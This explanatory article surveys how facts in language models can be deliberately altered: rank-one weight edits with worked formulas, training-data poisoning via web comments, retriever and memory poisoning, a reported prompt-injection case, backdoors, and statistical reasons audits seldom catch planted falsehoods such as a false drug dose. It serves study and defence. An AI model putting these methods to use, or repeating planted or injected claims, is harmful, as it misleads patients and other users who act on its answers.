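# Protecting deployed language models against knowledge manipulation, and the problem of detecting it

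## What is knowledge manipulation, and where can it happen?

Knowledge manipulation is the deliberate alteration of what a language model states as fact. Someone can do it by changing the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its answers), by planting text in its training data, or by changing the documents and notes that the model receives along with a question. It belongs to the study of attacks on machine-learning systems. It matters most where people act on an answer without checking it elsewhere.

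The maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) is 4,000 mg. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) uses this figure to illustrate an attack in which someone rewrites one association in a medical model's weights so that the model gives a dangerously high maximum. A patient who took twice the true maximum on its advice would risk liver damage. A doctor who tested the model on other drugs would find nothing wrong, because those answers would be unchanged. Beyond this illustration, the paper's experiments used 1,025 false biomedical statements and models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

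### Where a model's facts come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the computation repeats until the answer is complete. Han and colleagues used these probabilities to test a model's factual knowledge. They gave the model the unfinished sentence "Insulin is a common medication that treats" and compared the probability of "hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar, the correct answer) with that of "hypoglycemia" (low blood sugar, a wrong and dangerous one).

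The model computes $p_\theta(x_n \mid x_{<n})$, the probability of the next token $x_n$ given the preceding tokens $x_{<n}$, where $\theta$ is the set of all its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a weight as the strength of one connection between the simple processing units of a neural network. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Pretraining does this on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set to fit the model to a task or shape how it answers. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input, so they change from one question to the next while the weights stay the same.

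Someone can interfere with two parts of the formula, $\theta$ and $x_{<n}$, and a fact can come from either. If pretraining has stored the acetaminophen dose in the weights, the model can answer from the question alone. If the prompt includes the drug's leaflet, the model can take the dose from there. Many systems supply such text automatically through retrieval, which means fetching documents when a question comes in and adding them to the prompt.

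*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper on a tool for locating and editing facts in models, gives the usual formal definitions of a fact and a knowledge edit. A fact is a triplet of head, relation and tail, such as (acetaminophen, has a maximum daily dose of, 4,000 mg). A knowledge edit directly changes the model's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ to replace the tail. A good edit still holds when the user rephrases the question, and it does not change unrelated answers. Han and colleagues call this second property locality, while *KnowledgeDebugger* calls it specificity and uses "locality" for edits that change few weights.

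Researchers developed these methods to update outdated facts without retraining the whole model. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the methods also suit attackers, because someone planting a falsehood wants the same precise edit, free of side effects, that a maintainer wants. Evidence of an edit is therefore not, by itself, evidence of bad intent.

### Who can change a fact, and at what point

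*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups attackers by what they control: the training data, the model itself, the outside resources it takes in during use, or only the ability to send it queries. Very different people have these kinds of control over the life of a single model.

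Knowledge manipulation can first happen in the training corpus. Developers collect text from so many places that usually no single organisation controls all of it, and a published dataset may be only a list of web addresses. An attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. This is data poisoning, which means placing chosen text in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It requires no access to the developer's machines. In slides for a NIST talk, Vassilev put the share of the data that an attacker needs to poison at about 0.001%, though that figure is for inducing failures in general, not for altering a chosen fact. Attackers can also target later rounds of training, because some use examples and ratings from large numbers of people.

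Once a model's weights exist, anyone who can write to them can edit them. At first, only the developer's own staff can do this, and Youssef and colleagues point out that commercial models are not guaranteed to be safe from employees with access.

Anyone can modify an open-weight model (one whose weights are public). On public model hubs such as Hugging Face, people download models, modify them and upload the results for others. Youssef and colleagues object that the hubs do not verify whether an uploaded model came from the training its uploader describes. In their scenario, someone uploads a model for summarising news that may well summarise better than the original but also contains edits the uploader never mentioned. The original developer can do little about such copies, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

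Han and colleagues argue that privacy requirements push medical users towards models they can run on their own premises. A hospital might download a model from the hub, fine-tune it on local data and perhaps upload the new version for other groups. A fact altered in the original model can pass into every version derived from it. Fine-tuning creates further opportunities for manipulation, because whoever assembles the data can poison it and whoever runs the job can edit the resulting model. A company that keeps its weights private may still sell fine-tuning through an online interface, which Vassilev and colleagues count as a form of control over the model.

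The weights usually don't change once a model is deployed, and the text around the user's question becomes easier to attack. The application's developer can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's words. An attacker who can tamper with messages on their way to a remote model can add a false statement to the user's prompt. Youssef and colleagues also class this prompt-only technique as knowledge editing, although it changes no weights and inspecting them would not reveal it.

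Retrieval gives influence to anyone who can change a document the system might fetch. For a private collection, that mostly means employees and suppliers, but for the open web it means anyone who can publish a page. *When LLMs Learn to Lie*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, put a line on his own website asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Microsoft's Copilot then repeated the claim in its answers. Attackers can also target the retriever, the component that ranks passages by how well they match the question, which is often a model with its own weights. *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026) presents an attack that edits those weights to change which passages rank highest, without needing to edit the model that writes the answer.

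The last place where manipulation can happen is stored memory, the notes that an assistant keeps about a user from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) defines memory poisoning as an outsider's injection of unauthorised instructions or "facts" into those notes. Over 60 days, its security researchers found 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies in email traffic. These were ordinary businesses that had put instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button sent the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In the most aggressive attempts, companies tried to store whole paragraphs of marketing copy. It is unclear how many attempts worked, since the effect varied between assistants and over time.

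Someone can believe a manipulated model's false statement without ever having used the model. Youssef and colleagues divide the people involved with a model into creators, fine-tuners, direct users and indirect users. They rate indirect users as the most vulnerable, because someone reading a news article cannot tell that one of its claims came from an altered model the journalist used. This rating is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it fits how text circulates.

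### Errors, jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors

Language models also produce falsehoods that nobody planted, usually called hallucinations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information among the ordinary malfunctions of current systems. A false dose can appear in exactly the same words whether it was hallucinated or planted, so readers can't tell which it is from the sentence alone. Youssef and colleagues see a blind spot in how users respond, because those who notice a false answer put it down to an "AI mistake" and look no further.

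A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, so that the model produces material its developer meant to block. The attacker is the user, who knows what is going on. In knowledge manipulation, the user is normally the one deceived, and the question (such as "what is the maximum dose?") is one the model ought to answer. The techniques can still overlap. Han and colleagues found that their weight edits also weakened refusals, raising the success rate on a jailbreak benchmark from 2% to 58% for one model.

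Prompt injection is the use of text in the prompt to override the instructions that the model is supposed to follow. In the indirect form, which matters more here, a third party hides instructions in a web page, an email or some other text that the model reads for the user. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Riedl's line about time travel was an injection because it told the system what to do, and it was also knowledge manipulation because the system's output contained a false claim. A planted document that only states a wrong dose is knowledge manipulation but not prompt injection. It contains no instruction, so a filter that searches for instructions would miss it.

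A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a model to judge loan applications, where an attacker who has planted a backdoor gets approval whenever the application contains certain words. A backdoor can also carry a false fact, as when a model gives the wrong dose only if the question contains a certain phrase. But a false fact doesn't need a trigger, and the altered acetaminophen model would give its wrong figure to everyone who asked. An auditor has a fair chance of exposing an untriggered falsehood with a direct probe, meaning a question that asks for the possibly altered fact itself, provided somebody thinks to ask about that drug. To expose a backdoor, the auditor would also have to hit on the trigger.

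### What an auditor can see

An auditor who checks a model for altered facts has one of three levels of access. With output-only access, the auditor can only ask questions and read the answers. At the second level, which some providers offer, the auditor also sees token probabilities. With white-box access, the auditor can read the weights and activations. At every level, it matters a great deal whether the auditor also has a trusted reference, which is a copy of the model or a source of facts that the auditor has reason to believe is unaltered.

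| Access | Without a trusted reference | With a trusted reference |
|---|---|---|
| Output-only | Ask the same thing in several ways and look for contradictions | Compare the answers with a drug label, or with those of an unaltered copy |
| Token probabilities | Look for facts on which the probabilities seem oddly high or low | Compare the probabilities with the original's, including shifts too small to change the answer |
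| White-box | Search the weights and activations for traces of an edit | Compare the two sets of weights directly |

Suppose that tampering has lowered the probability of the correct word in the insulin sentence from 0.9 to 0.6. The model will usually still produce the correct word, so someone who reads only the answers will probably notice nothing. Someone who can see the probabilities still needs the original model's value for comparison to know that the probability has changed. Vassilev and colleagues list withholding such probabilities among the ways to hinder attackers, so a provider can have a sound security reason for denying them to an auditor.

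An auditor can use a drug label to show that a model gives a wrong dose, but not that someone tampered with the model. Comparing the model with a trusted copy shows whether it has changed, but the change may not have introduced anything false, since ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights. Few auditors have both kinds of reference and access to the weights. A hospital that downloaded its model has white-box access but may have no copy it can vouch for, while the customer of a commercial service can consult any number of drug labels but has no access to the weights.

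Two numbers describe how well a test for manipulation works. The detection rate is the share of manipulated cases that the test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases that it wrongly flags. Both are needed, because a test that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Altered facts are also likely to be rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 facts, of which 10 are altered, using a test with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The test flags 9 altered facts and about 100 sound ones, so about 11 in 12 flags are wrong.

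### Two meanings of built-in protection

A buyer who asks for a model with built-in protection could mean tamper resistance, a property trained into a model that makes unwanted later changes to its weights fail or take more effort. Youssef and colleagues suggest one version, a model whose general abilities break down after any edit made without a private key. They offer it as a research direction and admit that it may be hard to build.

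The buyer could also mean resistance to false text, so that the model keeps giving 4,000 mg when a web page or a stored note gives a different figure. This requires different defences and is hard to specify, because retrieval is meant to let new text override outdated knowledge in the model's weights. A model that ignored every document that contradicted its training would be safe from planted pages, but it couldn't use news reports to update what it learned in training.

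Neither protection can replace the other. A model with tamper-resistant weights can still repeat a false drug dose from a page it retrieves. If a falsehood entered through the training corpus, tamper resistance would make it harder to correct later. And a model that relies on its weights over retrieved documents will reject a correct drug label if someone has altered those weights to give a false dose.

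## How can a false fact be put into a model without changing the rest of its behaviour?

Anyone who can write to a model's weights can replace a fact using one example of the false statement and a few minutes of computing. An attacker who can only plant text in the training data has much less control, because the false statements compete with true ones and later training can weaken their effect. Researchers also understand weight editing better, because one of its main methods reduces to a formula short enough to work through by hand.

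### Facts as keys and values

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds to it twice. Attention adds information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward module uses only that token's hidden state, which it multiplies by one matrix of weights, passes through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the numbers it adds.

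Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the second matrix as a store of keys and values. The key is the matrix's input, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a subject such as the Space Needle. The value is the matrix's output, a vector that encodes what the model has learned about the subject, including that it stands in Seattle. If $W$ is the matrix and $k$ the key, the value is $v = Wk$. One matrix holds many such pairs, and nobody can read a fact from a single weight.

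They looked for evidence of this in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. They ran each factual statement through the model once normally, once with random noise added to the subject's name, and once with the noise but one hidden state restored to its normal value. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward module's contribution at that position brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

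This experiment shows where an intervention can restore a fact, but not that the weights there store it. So Meng and colleagues changed one of these matrices and checked whether the fact changed too.

### The rank-one edit

The aim is to find a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that turns a chosen key $k_*$ into a new value $v_*$ and changes the output for all other keys as little as possible. Put the existing keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values as the columns of $V$. The task is then to minimise $\|\hat{W}K - V\|$, the total error on the existing pairs, on the condition that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. This problem has an exact solution:

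$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}.$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix currently gives. The denominator is a single number that scales the gap so that the new key gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ is the (uncentred) covariance of the keys, a table of how strongly each pair of key components occurs together over many keys. Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text. The symbol $\top$ turns a column into a row, and $C^{-1}$ is the inverse of $C$. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so each of its rows is a multiple of that row.

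A case with two-dimensional keys shows how it works. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. The chosen key is $(1,0)$, and the editor wants it to give $(0,1)$. At present $Wk_* = (1,0)$, so the gap is $(0,1)-(1,0) = (-1,1)$. The denominator is 1, which makes $\Lambda = (-1,1)$. Then

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

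The edited matrix turns the key $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$, as intended, and still turns the key $(0,1)$ into $(0,1)$. If the two keys stood for two drugs, the edit would have changed what the matrix returns for one drug but not the other.

Real keys overlap, and there the edit does spread. The key $(1,1)$ gave $(1,1)$ before the edit and gives $(0,2)$ after it. For any key $k$, the formula implies that the output moves by

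$$(v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

so the fraction on the right determines how much of the change a different subject receives. $C$ steers the change away from directions that many keys use. Suppose the first component is large in most text and the second is rarely active, with $C$ holding 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and suppose the edited key is $(1,1)$. A key in the busy direction, $(1,0)$, then receives about 1% of the change, and a key in the quiet direction, $(0,1)$, receives about 99%. If $C$ were the identity, each would receive half. (The write-up by Han and colleagues defines $C$ from one key only. Such a matrix has no inverse when the key has more than one component, so the definition over many keys is the one to use.)

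These edits survive rephrasing because of how $k_*$ is chosen. Meng and colleagues averaged the keys that the module computes for the subject's name after various unrelated openings, so the key represents the subject and depends little on the wording of the question. To find $v_*$, they searched for a vector that, in place of the module's output, makes the model give the new answer. The search also penalised changes in how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that a model taught a new dose for a drug would still treat it as a drug in other answers.

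### How precise is a single edit?

To test the method, Meng and colleagues built a collection of 21,919 records, each containing a deliberately false statement, rephrasings of it, and "neighbours", which are other subjects that share the true answer. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, for example, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. The percentages below are for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of these records. The first two columns show how often the model assigns a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one, and the last shows how often it still assigns a higher probability to the true answer for a neighbour.

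| Method | False answer favoured, original wording | False answer favoured, rephrased | True answer favoured, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Rank-one edit | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning plants the false fact but corrupts related ones, and when the weight changes are capped, the new fact often fails to carry over to other wordings. The rank-one edit mostly avoids both problems. In one example, it changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model described Curie as a physician in several contexts but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, the same wrong field as before the edit. With two other editing methods, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist too.

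Fifteen volunteers judged the edited model's text somewhat less fluent than text from the capped fine-tuning. The edit also works in only one direction. After a change to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the model still completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" as before, so changing both takes two edits.

### Planting medical and everyday falsehoods

Han and colleagues used this kind of edit to plant their 1,025 false biomedical statements. They used four models dating from 2021 to 2024, and in a single layer of each they changed the second feed-forward matrix, which contains about 1.1% of a model's weights. A rank-one change can alter all $mn$ weights of a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, but only $m+n$ numbers are needed to describe it.

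The edits made the false completion more probable and the true one less probable, even when the prompts were rephrased. The false facts also appeared in free text. One edit presented nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar, and the edited model then described it that way in answers to differently framed questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the 1,025 test entries. A doctor checked 50 of them and judged 47 consistent with the intended false statement, so some of the full set are probably faulty.

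To check for side effects, the team measured perplexity, which rises when a model gives lower probabilities to the words that occur in ordinary text. Perplexity did not change, but this is weak evidence that the edit had no side effects, because perplexity averages over every token. If an edit cut the probability of one token in a 100,000-token test from 0.9 to 0.0001, perplexity would rise by less than 0.01%. The team's locality test is more informative because it covers facts outside the edit's scope, and the rank-one edit did better on it than fine-tuning.

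They also wrote 1,048 false statements tied to questions from the US Medical Licensing Examination and compared the answers of Llama-3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, before and after the attack. The answers changed for 36.0% of the questions. This figure includes changes from one wrong option to another and from wrong to right, so it is not an error rate. Nearly two-thirds of the answers stayed the same although the team had written a false statement for every question, which suggests that an edit affects answers to exam questions less reliably than it affects how the model fills in the last word of a sentence.

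Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, counted how often five edited models with 7 or 8 billion weights gave the false answer. They separated claims about everyday subjects ("Vaccines contain microchips") from claims in specialist vocabulary ("Osteoblasts impede myelination"). After a rank-one edit with an everyday claim, Llama-3 8B gave the false answer to 90% of direct questions, 70% of rephrased questions, and 72% of questions that used another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines". For specialist claims, these figures fell to 52%, 47% and 29%.

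Results varied widely between models. The same edit planted everyday claims in Alpaca-7B only 45% of the time, and on the four models other than Llama-3, specialist claims carried over to another name for the subject in only 6% to 17% of cases. These figures are well below the near-perfect scores on GPT-2 XL, probably in part because Meng and colleagues counted a success whenever the false answer was more probable than the true one, even if the model would have written something else. Putting the false statement in the prompt usually worked better than either kind of weight change.

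Chen and colleagues then looked for damage to Llama-3 8B's general abilities. After single rank-one edits that planted misinformation, its average score on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 62.4% to 61.1%. Scores on general knowledge, arithmetic and logical inference changed by less than 0.6 points. Edits that corrected a genuine error lowered the yes-or-no score slightly more, to 59.9%. Someone with only these four scores couldn't tell whether the model had been edited, or whether an edit was malicious or helpful.

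But planting one biased sentence about gender also made the model's answers more biased on race, religion and sexual orientation. None of the four general tests would have picked this up, so "no side effects" only means no effects on the tests that were run. The evidence that a planted fact can go unnoticed is much stronger for a neutral-sounding fact, such as a dose, than for a claim with social content.

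### Is editing a neglected risk?

Youssef and colleagues argue that editing takes few resources and is easy to obtain. In their comparison, full fine-tuning takes thousands of examples to change a fact and updates every weight, while popular forms of fine-tuning that use less computation take hundreds of examples. A rank-one edit takes one example and changes at most 1% of the weights. A later method that handles many facts at once took almost 170 seconds to edit ten facts in a model with 7 billion weights. Another took less than 7 seconds, but the user must first train a second network to predict the weight changes.

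They argue that institutions have neglected the problem. In early 2025, they say, most regulation dealt with the training process and its data, and the safety policies of developers and government institutes dealt with dangers in the model as its developer made it. They count the EU's AI Act as a partial exception, because it recognises deliberate alteration of a model and requires measures to prevent it.

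Youssef and colleagues argue that a false fact added by editing may be harder to detect than the falsehoods unedited models already produce, because many methods for finding bias and misinformation look for patterns across a model's answers, and a model with one altered fact may show no pattern. This seems right, and it is the best argument in the paper. The paper has weaker evidence that anyone would edit a model maliciously, since the malicious uses it lists are all demonstrations by researchers on models they controlled.

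They also address the objection that editing ruins models. Some single rank-one edits have made a model collapse, meaning it could no longer predict ordinary text properly. Long series of edits have made models lose earlier edits and eventually become unusable. Youssef and colleagues reply that small changes to the method prevent the collapses. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), however, found that even dozens of edits can weaken a model's safety behaviour and that more edits weaken it further. It concluded that existing methods are impractical in production.

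The damage from repeated editing is a more serious problem for maintainers than for attackers. Keeping a model up to date takes thousands of edits, but changing one drug dose takes one or two, so the damage gives little protection against an attacker who wants to alter a single fact.

### Do altered facts last?

An edited model can give the new answer when probed directly but return to the old one when certain text comes before the question. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. They edited models with 7 to 14 billion weights, then put one of three short texts before the question: an encyclopaedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question that mentioned it, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" With the encyclopaedia summary, Llama-3 8B returned to the old answer in 55% of cases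 after a rank-one edit, and in more than 70% after edits by two newer methods. All three methods had scored 95% or higher on direct probes.

Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which edited models had reverted, so those percentages show that reversion happens and that methods differ, but not how often an arbitrary fact would revert. Every added text also contains the old answer, so some of the effect may be copying from the prompt. The team found a further cause inside the model. Certain attention components in the later layers still carried the old fact and fed it into the answer, and the edit had not changed those components.

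This is little help to the person deceived, because a patient who already knows to mention 4,000 mg doesn't need to ask for the dose.

Whether an altered fact survives fine-tuning matters more to a hospital that adapts a downloaded model to its own data. Han and colleagues claim that it does, but they tested persistence within a single conversation, with unrelated questions in between. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so the test didn't measure whether the fact survives fine-tuning.

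Youssef and colleagues cite an experiment in which Li and colleagues inserted backdoors by editing, and the backdoors survived fine-tuning. Backdoors probably survive more easily than other edits because ordinary fine-tuning data rarely contains the trigger, so training has few chances to undo the behaviour it sets off. But if a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own guidelines, they might state the correct dose of a drug many times. That would probably weaken an edit that changed the dose, though none of these experiments tested this.

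### False statements in the training data

Poisoning works through the ordinary training process. Training raises the probability of each token that follows the text before it, and it does so for false sentences in the same way as for true ones. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the training text completes a sentence with the false answer and the rest completes it with the true one. If the model gives the false answer probability $q$, its average training error is

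$$-\rho\log q-(1-\rho)\log(1-q),$$

and this is smallest when $q=\rho$. On this simple account the false answer becomes the likelier one only when false statements outnumber true ones. Real training is messier, because the wording varies and the model may already have learned the fact, but the calculation gives a useful baseline.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested something close to this in continual pretraining, where a developer trains a finished model further on new text to keep it current. They took 52 facts with plausible false alternatives, such as the tiger being the fastest animal or hockey players hitting a ball, and wrote up both versions in styles such as news reports, forum posts and encyclopaedia entries. They then trained open-weight Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on these texts, varying the share of false versions.

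When 10% of the versions were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% false, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, they gave it over 55% of the time, up to about 64%. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of more than 55% for 50% and above, but the results at 50% are lower.) The models mostly moved from the true answer to the false one without becoming vaguer. The shift often came suddenly after a long stretch with no visible change. With only false versions in the data, it became visible after about 1,000 training steps.

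The false answers spread to several forms of question, and models at an early stage of the poisoning could write coherent justifications for them, for example that helium has four protons. In Russian, the models' answers more often became unclear than false.

Some of Churina and colleagues' results contradict their claim that this method changes specific facts and leaves overall performance intact. Scores on a commonsense test fell sharply in every poisoned condition, far more than in models given the same kind of further training without the falsehoods. Some models stopped following instructions about answer format, and after longer training their justifications broke down into repetition. The training text contained only the 52 facts, which may account for part of the damage. In practice, a developer's update would mix a few falsehoods into a lot of other text, and it is hard to tell from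 this experiment what would happen then.

Each percentage is the share of statements about one fact that are false, not the share of the whole corpus. It's unclear whether this makes obscure facts easier targets. A falsehood about a subject that few pages mention could reach 50% with very little text, but the models in this experiment changed their answers more readily on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones.

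### How much poison is enough?

Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining, regardless of the size of the model or its dataset, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). This result concerns behaviour that appears when a trigger is present, and does not show that 250 documents can change what a model says about an ordinary fact.

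The baseline above suggests why the two might differ. If hardly anyone else uses the trigger phrase, nearly all the text that follows it in the corpus comes from the attacker, however large the corpus is. With a false drug dose, the corpus also contains pages that give the right dose, and the number of those pages grows with the corpus. The experiment did not establish this explanation, but it is plausible enough to be a reason not to apply the figure of 250 to false beliefs.

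Graf and colleagues studied whether an attacker could get text into the corpus through public comment sections, which let strangers add text to pages without buying the domain. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the text into stored copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed standard language and quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data.

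At this rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. They acknowledge that their estimate of the rate may be too high, because many sites may block bots in ways that a stored page doesn't show, and that it relies on one developer's published filters. They also tested text in online advertisements for comparison, and none of it got into the data.

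They also found that false claims in ordinary prose often survive a cleaning step that some developers use, in which a model rewrites web text before training. About two-thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning, whereas rewriting removed most of the poison that consisted of odd strings meant to produce nonsense or repeated instructions.

To measure the effect on models, the researchers trained five small ones, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on data with planted comparisons between rival companies such as Boeing and Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. With 0.1% of training tokens poisoned, the largest model favoured the promoted company 71.5% of the time, 19 percentage points more than a clean model of the same size. With 0.001% poisoned, the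 difference was still 11 points.

Most of this effect disappeared during instruction tuning, the stage that usually follows pretraining, in which developers fine-tune the model on examples of requests and good replies. The difference in the largest model shrank from 19 points to 2.6, although the tuning data contained nothing about the companies. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Planted text without question-and-answer labels is harder to filter out, but it left no measurable effect in the largest model after tuning.

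This is evidence that poisoning can fade, at least in small models and for this kind of target. A preference between two aircraft makers is also an easier target than an established fact, because there is no correct answer for the rest of the corpus to repeat. The paper's 0.13% figure refers to pages, while its training experiments count tokens. A comment of about 37 words is a small part of most pages, so an attacker who reached 0.13% of pages would have poisoned a much smaller share of the tokens.

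### The routes compared

The table lists these routes. It omits false documents that a model reads when answering a question, because they do not change its weights or training. The experiments used different models and measures, so percentages in different rows are not directly comparable.

| Route | Access needed | Cost | Spread to related questions | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one weight edit | Permission to write to the weights | One example and at most 1% of the weights, per Youssef and colleagues | 32% to 70% of rephrased questions about everyday claims, per Chen and colleagues; no spread to the reversed statement | Almost none on general tests after one edit; more bias after a biased one; damage grows with the number of edits |
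| Fine-tuning one layer on the false statement | Permission to write to the weights | One example | 15% to 72% of rephrased questions about everyday claims, per Chen and colleagues | Neighbouring facts often change too, per Meng and colleagues |
| False text in continual pretraining | Influence over the text used for an update | False versions in the majority before most answers changed, per Churina and colleagues | Several forms of question; weaker in another language | Large drop in commonsense scores, in training text that held only the test facts |
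| Comments planted on public web pages | Ability to post on other people's sites | About 190,000 attempts for 250 documents, from the estimate by Graf and colleagues | Unseen comparisons of the same companies shifted by 19 points, then by 2.6 after instruction tuning | The main training experiments measured only the targeted preferences |

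## Why do a model's answers rarely reveal that its knowledge was altered?

Someone who suspects that a model has been tampered with will usually start by asking it questions. Anyone with a drug label can check a dose the model gives, so the article in Communications of the ACM goes too far in claiming that people using a manipulated chatbot cannot detect the problem. But the check only helps a person who thinks to ask about the right drug, and most audits of a whole model fail because they never ask about it.

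### The chance of asking the right question

Suppose a model can answer questions about 1,000,000 facts and an attacker has altered 10 of them. An auditor picks 10,000 facts at random, asks about each one directly, and recognises every false answer. Each question has a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing on an altered fact, so the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{10}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 9.5\%.$$

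More than nine in ten such audits would find nothing. For a 95% chance of finding an altered fact, the auditor needs about 300,000 questions, or about 259,000 if no question repeats. As a rule of thumb, if a share $p$ of the facts is altered, the auditor needs about $3/p$ questions for a 95% chance.

Even the figure of 300,000 questions assumes that the model gives the false answer every time someone asks about an altered fact. Chen and colleagues found that Llama-3 8B gave the planted answer to 70% of rephrased questions about everyday claims. If an auditor's wording also brings out the false answer 70% of the time, the auditor would need about 430,000 questions.

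Auditors can narrow their search because attackers don't pick facts at random. Someone who wants to harm patients or promote a product will alter a fact that people act on. If the auditor lists 20,000 such facts and all 10 altered ones are among them, 10,000 random questions from the list have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, and about 6,000 are enough for a 95% chance. If only one of the 10 is on the list, 10,000 questions have about a 39% chance of finding it, which is still four times the chance when sampling from everything. If none is on the list, the chance is zero. The audit therefore depends on how well the auditor guesses what the attacker would alter, and an attacker who sees the list can choose a fact that isn't on it.

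A computer can easily put 300,000 questions to a model, but checking the replies requires a reliable answer to each question, which is harder to get.

### Ordinary errors outnumber planted ones

Suppose the model gets 5% of questions wrong without any tampering. (The 5% is an assumption, and real error rates depend heavily on the model and the subject.) The 10,000 random questions then produce about 500 ordinary errors but cover, on average, 0.1 altered facts. A false answer among the results has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a planted one.

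Counting errors doesn't reveal the alteration, because the number of ordinary errors would vary by about 22 from one random set of 10,000 questions to another, too much for anyone to notice an extra 0.1 errors.

The list of likely targets helps the auditor find altered facts, but they are still hard to tell from ordinary errors. If all 10 altered facts were on a list of 20,000, the auditor's 10,000 questions would cover 5 of them on average and turn up the same 500 ordinary errors, so about 1 false answer in 100 would be planted. If the model made only 10 ordinary errors on those questions, the share would be 1 in 3. Planted facts should therefore become easier to pick out as models become more accurate, at least in subjects where their accuracy is very high.

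A model can also give a false answer because it was trained on false text that nobody wrote to mislead it. Such errors are especially hard to distinguish from the effects of data poisoning, because training treats both kinds of text in the same way. The difference is the writer's intent, which even a complete record of the model's weights might not contain. Several false answers that all favour one company would be some evidence of intent, but a single false answer, such as a wrong drug dose, gives an auditor no such pattern to examine.

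Answers that a model makes up on the spot are different, because they often change when somebody asks again.

### Asking again, and asking how sure the model is

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) built a test on this instability in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They call an answer a "confabulation" if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick each word. For example, when a model is asked the same question several times about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

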